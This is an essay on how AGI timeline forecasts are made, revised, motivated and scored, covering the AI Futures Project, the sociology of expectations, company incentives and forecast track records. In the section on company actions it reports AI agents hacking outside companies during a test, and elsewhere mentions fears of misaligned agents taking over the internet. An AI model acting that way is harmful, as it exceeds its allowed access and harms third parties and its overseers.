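Members of these communities disagree about how much to trust one another's timelines. In 2021 Lifland put the median date for transformative AI at about 2060. He generally assumed that people who worked on AI safety were biased towards early dates or had joined because they already believed in them. The next year he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and moved his date to about 2050. It was reasonable to discount his peers' dates because of these selection effects, but he now thinks they were right to expect AGI sooner than he did.

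In November 2026, people also disagreed about whom to trust. Mowshowitz complained that people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same pace. Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed the report's findings, thought people were changing their minds too quickly because of a single report.

The argument partly mixes up two questions. People can report the estimate their own reasoning implies, often called an *inside view*, or their estimate after allowing for what others think, called an *all-things-considered view*. Someone deciding whether to retrain or save for retirement should use the second, because it takes into account what well-informed people think. But someone combining many people's forecasts needs the first, because combining estimates that already reflect one another counts the same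 evidence repeatedly. After the 2021 survey, one commenter suggested asking for both, which surveys could easily do, and predicted that the all-things-considered answers would be closer together.

Forecasters may still find it hard to say what they would think on their own. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at his numbers more carefully, he decided he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, and added that his views weren't very stable.

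### When the date passes

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of what groups do when a prediction fails. It is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her telepathic messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group by pretending to believe.

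No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then started seeking it and became keener to win converts. The psychologists concluded that committed believers who support one another may respond to a failed prediction by believing more strongly and recruiting more people. They explained this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

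*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that this account is largely false. Members had been recruiting well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of the most important members, had sent two press releases and lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the prediction failed, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered with the group: they fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax.

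Later researchers mostly failed to find the same pattern in other groups. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group that didn't respond to a failed prediction with lasting conviction and recruiting, and of a Baha'i group that became smaller and less enthusiastic. Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several failed dates, but their recruiting suffered. Kelly adds that surviving groups are easier to study than groups that have vanished, so scholars have probably overestimated how often groups survive. For instance, an influential 1985 review gave five examples of survival, but two of those groups had disintegrated immediately, another had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth.

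Psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance in many other ways, so the theory doesn't depend on evidence from Martin's group. But her followers are no longer evidence that AI forecasters will become more fervent when their predicted dates pass.

*When Prophecy Fails* also influenced the rationalists' ideas about groups. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong post, notes that Yudkowsky relied on the book for his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". He argues that when a prediction fails, the doubters leave, and the remaining members are on average more committed than the group was before. The average could rise without anybody becoming more confident. Suppose five members are 90% sure of a belief and five are 40% sure, for an average of 65%. After a failure, everyone becomes 10 points less sure, and the five doubters, now at 30%, leave. The average among those who stay is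 80%. Researchers therefore need to follow individuals, including those who leave, to see how people respond to a failed prediction.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are fairly easy to track over time because its members publish them under their own names and explain most of the changes. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

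| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The project's forecasting models, with an allowance by Lifland for errors in them |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to a model, and evidence that AI had slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | | Broad agreement with Greenblatt's assessment |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo); early results from a new model (Lifland) |
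| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments (Lifland); none listed for Kokotajlo |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | New methods and updated estimates |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all authors | same range | METR's report on Anthropic |

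In the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Kokotajlo's August revision followed a conversation with Greenblatt. That month, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress in 2025 had probably been somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible at the start of the year.

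Several newspapers presented these changes as the failure of a confident prediction. The AI Futures Project replied that its authors had never been confident of 2027, and that the newspapers had compared their old most likely year with a later median. It admitted that it hadn't reported the old medians very prominently. The title *AI 2027* was also likely to make them sound confident.

In April 2026 the forecast dates began to move earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of how long it took for the length of coding tasks AI could complete to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for fully automated coding. He had thought it would need AI that could reliably do tasks that take a person three years, and now thought one year would be enough. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*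 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put automated coding in 2028.

For the August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI's boost to programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The forecasters became "somewhat more confident" because these methods and the old one gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", but he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, so a general leaning towards early or late dates would have affected them all. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and said they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs. The members also decided that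 their dates would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Some had already assumed this and others may not have, so the new dates aren't perfectly comparable with the old ones.

Three months later, METR's report surprised them. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They moved their dates and tried to work out why the model had been wrong, a very different response from the one the psychologists claimed Martin's followers had. But the surprise also suggests they had been too confident in August.

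The pattern of the revisions is weak evidence about motive. Kokotajlo moved his date later several times in a row and then earlier several times in a row, which might mean that he adjusts too slowly to new evidence. But a series of small moves in one direction can also be rational, because each month without a breakthrough should usually push the expected date a little later, even if a breakthrough would suddenly bring it much closer.

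Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the November evidence "suspiciously asymmetric". He points to evidence on the other side, such as Google DeepMind becoming a leading lab again with models whose development apparently relied less on automated research. One could test his suspicion by checking whether forecasters who moved their dates sharply after METR's report move them back as readily if later reports are disappointing.

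Sceptics rarely face a comparable test, because saying only that AGI is a long way off does not commit them to a date. They could create such a test by listing what they expect AI will still be unable to do at the end of 2027.

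## Money, careers and the uses of a prediction

Forecasters sometimes help bring about what they forecast because people act on what they say. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. A prediction about AI could work similarly if it persuades people to fund the AI's development.

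Sociologists who study this process in science and technology call their field the *sociology of expectations*. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, describes it in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* as the study of how people informally produce and circulate expectations. An overview that van Lente co-wrote, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), argues that expectations guide people's work, attract allies and encourage investment. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) think expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown that it is useful.

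Expectations can attract money without being accurate. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, notes that early hype often far exceeds the results.

### Moore's law as a shared target

Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast in technology. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, Moore explains that he came up with it in 1965 while writing a magazine article to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. He noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and extended the trend for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. He had no strong view on how precise this was, and his argument didn't require it to be precise.

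Chipmakers then began to use the trend as a target. Moore says companies worked to stay on the curve because they knew they had to in order to remain competitive. Japanese firms became formidable competitors once they could see where the industry was going. By 1997 the industry was drawing up road maps for staying on the curve and spending $20–30 billion a year on research.

The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* why the chip industry needed a target. Different companies supply the tools and materials for each of the many steps in making a chip, and they have to plan changes years ahead without knowing exactly what the others are doing. A toolmaker that expects everyone else to be ready for the next generation of chips has to be ready too. According to Mody, even chief executives feel locked in, because they believe their partners and competitors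 are.

Belief alone didn't set the pace, though. In 1975 Moore changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. At that rate, 60 components would have become only about 1,900 in ten years. Mollick (2006) finds the praise for Moore's law curious given the law's actual record. Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor, thinks the pace is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to change it. Mody explains more convincingly why firms kept investing, but they could only meet targets that physics allowed.

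### From a forecast to a company

Predictions of AGI, including frightening ones, have attracted money in much the same way. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In 2015 he helped found OpenAI as a non-profit meant to make AI benefit humanity. Former OpenAI executives later founded Anthropic, which presented itself as more concerned with safety.

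O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes how researchers joined the companies because that was where people were building the future. Investors, including Microsoft with $13 billion for OpenAI, put in money because AGI seemed near. The companies bought computing power and built better models, and journalists presented each improvement as a step towards AGI. That made the prediction more believable and the next investment easier to get. Meanwhile, other approaches to AI lost researchers and funding.

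AGI is a vaguer target than Moore's law, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI, while anyone can count the components on a chip. AI companies also have paying customers, so the prediction is no longer their only way to raise money, though it still helps. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row as it prepared for a stock market listing, but also boasted of a $30 trillion potential market.

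An invented example shows how far a forecast can help itself along. Suppose that AGI by 2035 requires both enormous investment and a method that works. Without a confident forecast, the chance of the investment is 30%. With one, it is 90%. If somebody does pay, there is a 20% chance that the method works. The forecast raises the probability of AGI by 2035 from

0.3 × 0.2 = 6% to 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.

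It has tripled its own chance of coming true, and it is still probably wrong.

A warning can make a forecast less likely to come true, or more likely. Governments may heed it and prevent the disaster. But a company that fears a careless rival may decide to build the AI first, and the rival may reason the same way, much as the chipmakers did.

### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that the people who help to build a technology don't necessarily trust it most. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the knowledge about the missiles' accuracy knew what could go wrong and had doubts. People who were committed to the missiles but at some distance from that work had the fewest doubts, while outsiders and supporters of rival weapons had many. The "trough" is the dip in the middle of a graph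 of doubt against distance from the work.

AI seems to fit this pattern when the question is whether people can control it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Among Claude's users, by contrast, the people who used it most were the most optimistic. But Marks gave only his own impression, and a senior manager may be further from the experiments than a junior engineer.

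AI fits MacKenzie's pattern less well on the question of how fast it will improve. Anthropic's staff expected much faster progress than the public did, and AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. But these comparisons leave out the people MacKenzie would expect to be most certain, such as investors and managers who have committed their firms to AI. They also compare dates instead of confidence, and someone can give 2030 as a best guess while being very unsure. A proper test would ask engineers, investors, corporate customers and the public for a range of dates, and compare how wide the ranges are.

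### Whether the predictions serve the companies

Many critics think that talk of superintelligence is mainly good for business. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made this case in December 2025, calling the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" whose effects are "neither accidental nor benign".

On this account, hope and fear both help AI companies. Investors may overlook a company's losses if they believe it is building humanity's last invention, and governments must consult the company as a guardian if that invention could also kill everyone. Debates about extinction also draw attention away from biased software, pollution from data centres and the algorithmic surveillance of workers. O'Sullivan adds that AGI always seems to be five to twenty years away, a range that justifies investment now while putting off accountability.

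Forecasts of transformative AI have become shorter, which leaves forecasters less time to put off accountability. AI researchers' expected wait for human-level machines shrank a good deal between 2016 and 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

The rest of the argument leads to testable predictions. If it is right, people with nothing to gain would be less alarmed than company leaders. Companies would support warnings that cost them nothing, avoid costly ones, and choose profit over safety when the two conflict. People who hear about extinction would worry less about present harms.

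### People with less to gain

Fear of superintelligence is much older than the leading AI companies. Good and Vinge wrote about its dangers before anyone could make billions from it, and many AI researchers outside those companies now share some of that fear. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and could speak more freely, signed a statement on extinction risk alongside the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, as TIME reported. More than 800 people have called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, a step that would hardly help the companies. They include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*.

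None of these people is perfectly disinterested. State lawmakers who described recent AI behaviour as "alarming" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had their own laws to defend. Outsiders may also have picked up their fears from people in the industry. Still, the companies clearly didn't invent the warnings, though they may have spread them.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Nolan reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that companies were "gambling with our lives", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Marks, speaking in a personal capacity, also supported much of what Coxon said.

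This is hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares while its staff were saying that it couldn't reliably control its product. Coxon may not have given up much money, since employees can often keep shares they have already earned, but he had little to gain from making Anthropic look powerful after he left. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, and their posts might have made the company sound honest and its technology impressive, but a publicity department would probably have chosen a less risky way to do that.

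### What the companies were willing to support

The open letters fit the commercial explanation better. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Musk was the only AI company leader to back the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Company leaders did sign that year's statement on extinction risk, which asked for no restrictions.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 entries from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymous signers got no personal publicity, so they probably supported the request sincerely. But signing also required little commitment. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination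 to pace automated research*, in The Decoder, points out that the letter didn't call for a stop or a pause, and that the signers, who included Amodei, disagreed with one another.

Company leaders later went further. In June, Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown or pause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Limiting the rate of progress would require other companies to take part, and he said a coordinated plan would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

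If an AI developer calls for everyone to slow down but refuses to slow down alone, we can't tell his motive from the call. Critics can read the refusal as proof that he puts profit first, but he might also sincerely fear AI and think less careful rivals would take the lead if he slowed down.

The steps companies take on their own are better evidence, and they are mixed. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents hacked into outside companies during a test, and Sam Altman said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But on 28 August OpenAI started training a significantly more powerful model. Anthropic kept preparing for its stock market listing.

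In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether predictions of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Among the 10,800 participants, those who read headlines about catastrophic AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. But O'Sullivan's complaint is partly about governments and research funding, which a headline experiment can't measure.

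### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Large companies may welcome strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", has criticized Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. He preferred to restrain them through product liability rather than a system of official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

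Sacks is right that a company can slow down whenever it likes. Amodei answers that one company slowing down won't slow the others, and that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

Karpf makes the charge in more detail. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If the industry paid them well, they would depend on it, and if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them did, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors can do similar work because the government requires banks to accept them. This is a good objection to relying on companies to accept evaluators voluntarily, but Amodei also wants governments to require other companies to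 accept them.

O'Sullivan accuses the companies of using their warnings to avoid regulation, while Sacks accuses them of using the warnings to get it. Both could be partly right if companies want rules about future superintelligence instead of rules about present harms. But a critic should say in advance which rules would count against the theory. For example, rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power burden the largest developers and exempt small ones, so a company trying to drive out small rivals wouldn't want them.

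### The interests of sceptics

Sceptics also have financial interests. In an interview in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He is a venture capitalist, and investors in technology often gain from lighter regulation. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses an existential risk, left Meta and founded a company to pursue a different approach from the one behind today's leading models. If those models led straight to AGI, his company would have less to offer.

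Academic critics have less money at stake, but they have reputations and readers to lose. Karpf has spent years critiquing tech executives' manifestos, and someone known for exposing hype would find it awkward to say that the hype was true. A researcher who studies algorithmic bias also has a professional reason to want funding and attention to stay on present harms.

Superforecasters come closest to being rewarded only for accuracy, so they should be less sceptical than these critics if self-interest explains most scepticism. In the 2022 tournament they thought extinction from AI very unlikely, which shows that people can doubt it without having investments to protect. But the median superforecaster also thinks AGI will probably arrive this century, which weakens the claim by some critics that the whole idea is a sales pitch. Superforecasters have a professional interest too, since their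 reputation depends on not being swayed by dramatic stories.

### Lying and believing

People can benefit from a prediction they sincerely believe. O'Sullivan mostly describes a deliberate strategy, whereas Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says. Self-interest can also shape sincere beliefs. Investors may fund the founders who expect the most, companies may hire applicants who share that view, and employees may look harder for flaws in arguments that threaten their work. As a result, the industry could exaggerate a great deal even if nobody lied.

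Private messages can help distinguish lying from sincere bias, though they can be ambiguous. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, suggests that the argument for racing wasn't invented for the public. But Musk was rich, was known to fear AI and soon helped fund OpenAI, so Altman may have chosen the argument to win his support.

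Other kinds of evidence would help more:

| | If a person exaggerates on purpose | If interest has shaped a sincere belief |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages to people they needn't persuade | More moderate than their public statements | Much the same |
| Anonymous forecasts with large rewards for accuracy | More moderate | Little changed |
| Their own savings and long-term plans | Those of someone who expects little change | Those of someone who expects upheaval |
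| After leaving and selling their shares | The claims stop or soften quickly | The belief lasts, or fades slowly |

Checking old forecasts against events wouldn't distinguish deliberate exaggeration from sincere belief, because a liar and a believer could make the same mistaken forecast. Evidence from former employees is more useful. Researchers could ask sceptical academics and staff at AI companies for private forecasts every year, and keep asking after they change jobs or sell their shares. To test for deliberate exaggeration, the researchers could pay a random half of each group for accuracy and compare their forecasts with those of the unpaid half.

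## How the forecasts have fared

Several leading AI researchers put dates on their predictions in the field's early decades, and the best-known of these predictions were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic. In a 1957 lecture, Simon predicted on behalf of both that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" within ten years. A program arguably did this in 1996, when it proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s.

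In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they could do very little of it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Nobody had built one by 1978. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. (The article was by Brad Darrach, the journalist whom Armstrong and Sotala's data mix-up had turned into an expert.)

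These quotations are famous because they were wrong, so they are a biased sample of what researchers thought at the time. The chess forecast also shows that someone could have predicted the date exactly and still been badly wrong about what would follow. Many people had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world champion, but Deep Blue, which did so in 1997, could only play chess.

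### The 2022 tournament after three years

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four measures.

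| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives 10% to something that then happens hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but four surprises in the same direction look bad. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But a better language model tends to improve on every test at once, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

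Experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The forecasts about climate technology help explain this. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon removal. Expecting faster change than cautious forecasters do is therefore not a reliable rule for technology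 in general.

Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But they didn't beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and continuing the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat continuing the trend.

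The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range fears deserved more trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. Neither sceptics nor worried experts can therefore claim that the better forecasters share their view. A modest link could have gone undetected, because there were only 38 questions and the differences in accuracy were small. More answers are due in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will by then say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

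### A proof that may not count

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, which partly excuses their errors. LEAP's panelists made theirs in August and September 2025, just after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. They estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

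On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) also list the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow, among those resolved that year with substantial help from AI.

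The 10% forecast was too low as a prediction about mathematics, but it will probably score well. Under the terms Murphy and colleagues set, the answer is "no" without a report from the Clay Institute. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the institute's rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. At least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof. A solution from 2026 can't meet those conditions by the end of 2027, so Mayland gave 2% for that date.

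If the question resolved "no", LEAP's squared-error scoring would give Mayland's 2% forecast a penalty of 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% forecast a penalty of 0.01. A panelist who correctly foresaw the proofs but ignored the question's detailed conditions and answered 95% would receive a penalty of about 0.90.

The 2030 forecast is harder to defend by pointing to the detailed rules. A proof published by the end of 2028 could qualify by the end of 2030. If a panelist thought there was a 50% chance that the institute would act in time, an answer of 20% would imply at most a 40% chance of a proof by the end of 2028. Mayland himself, who knew the rules, gave 40% for 2030, twice the median.

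Panelists' written reasons also suggest that many of them doubted the technology and not just the paperwork. Some pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others thought that language models recombine known techniques and couldn't supply the new concepts that such problems need. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and some mathematicians it was working with had nearly solved one of the seven, and might need another 12 to 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis turned out to be much closer, even though he had something to sell and the institute's president had no obvious stake in AI.

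Another group, of more than 1,000 AI researchers, was further off. In December 2024, their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. A two-year rule, or even the seven years before the institute recognised its first solution, wouldn't explain a gap that large.

### FrontierMath, tier by tier

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. LEAP's question covered only the first three of its four tiers, which range from very hard undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist. Panelists gave a middle forecast and a score they thought the best AI had a one-in-four chance of beating.

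| Best score on Tiers 1–3 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Level the median expert gave a one-in-four chance of beating | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| What happened | 41% | 94% by September 2026 | |

The 2025 result was high but just within the range that a typical expert thought likely. The 2026 result was above that range, and AI had passed the experts' optimistic figure for the end of 2030 more than four years early.

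The 94% comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which Todd compares it with his own LEAP forecast. It is easy to confuse with another figure from that autumn, the 98% that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces for Tier 4, whose problems can take experts weeks or months. The 98% is more impressive, but it is for a revised version of a tier that LEAP's question left out, so it can't be used to score the panel.

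### Eighteen months, group by group

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and AI experts made smaller ones. Todd says he underestimated it too, although people had accused him in early 2025 of believing company hype.

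| Who | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters | AI assisting with 4% of work by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Over 40% a year early |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% a year early |
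| The authors of *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| Company leaders | Something within six months | It took six to 18 months |

The last row is Todd's rule of thumb for interpreting company leaders' predictions. He thinks they were mostly the only group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Others have judged them much more harshly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September and marked four as misses. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

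The disagreement is partly about scoring. The ledger marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that is thirty years late. It is also meant to collect the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most. But Todd's rule is generous to leaders, because a forecast of six months that takes 18 is out by a factor of three, which is more than slight optimism.

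*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, although revenue exceeded its forecast. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the speed of measurable progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed 18 months after its start would take 24 months. They had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%.

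Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure that would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old and new trends. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test could be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, a mistake closely related to exponential-growth bias. If many forecasters made the same guess about the speed-up, their errors had the same cause, and a slowdown could have made them all look too optimistic instead. Todd's scoring is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued publicly that AGI might come by 2030.

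People who expected fast progress have overestimated it on some tests and underestimated it on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. At the start of 2025 their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 81% actual).

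Within that group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could be chance. Epoch AI suggests that accuracy and early dates may not go together because a person can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores bring AI only a little closer to replacing people.

### Revenue, jobs and output

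Forecasts about society have a more mixed record. The combined revenue of three leading AI companies reached $30.4 billion a year by the end of 2025, almost double the $16 billion that Epoch AI's respondents had expected. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The most dramatic predictions about work failed. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, but radiologists are still working. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might that year "materially change the output of companies", which AI Forecast Ledger counts as a miss. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post, recalls a commentator who predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement.

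Todd found that by October 2026 AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment. This implies that it had not had a large effect on labour productivity either, since that is output divided by the work that goes into it. Change was slower than it would have been if agents had transformed companies in 2025, as some people expected. But it was roughly what most forecasters had predicted, including Todd, who wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

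AI revenue can grow rapidly while the economy barely changes. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in AI revenue is about a third of 1% of it, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. If revenue kept growing several-fold a year, it would soon be a significant share of the economy, but that growth may not continue. Revenue also differs from the value that customers get from AI.

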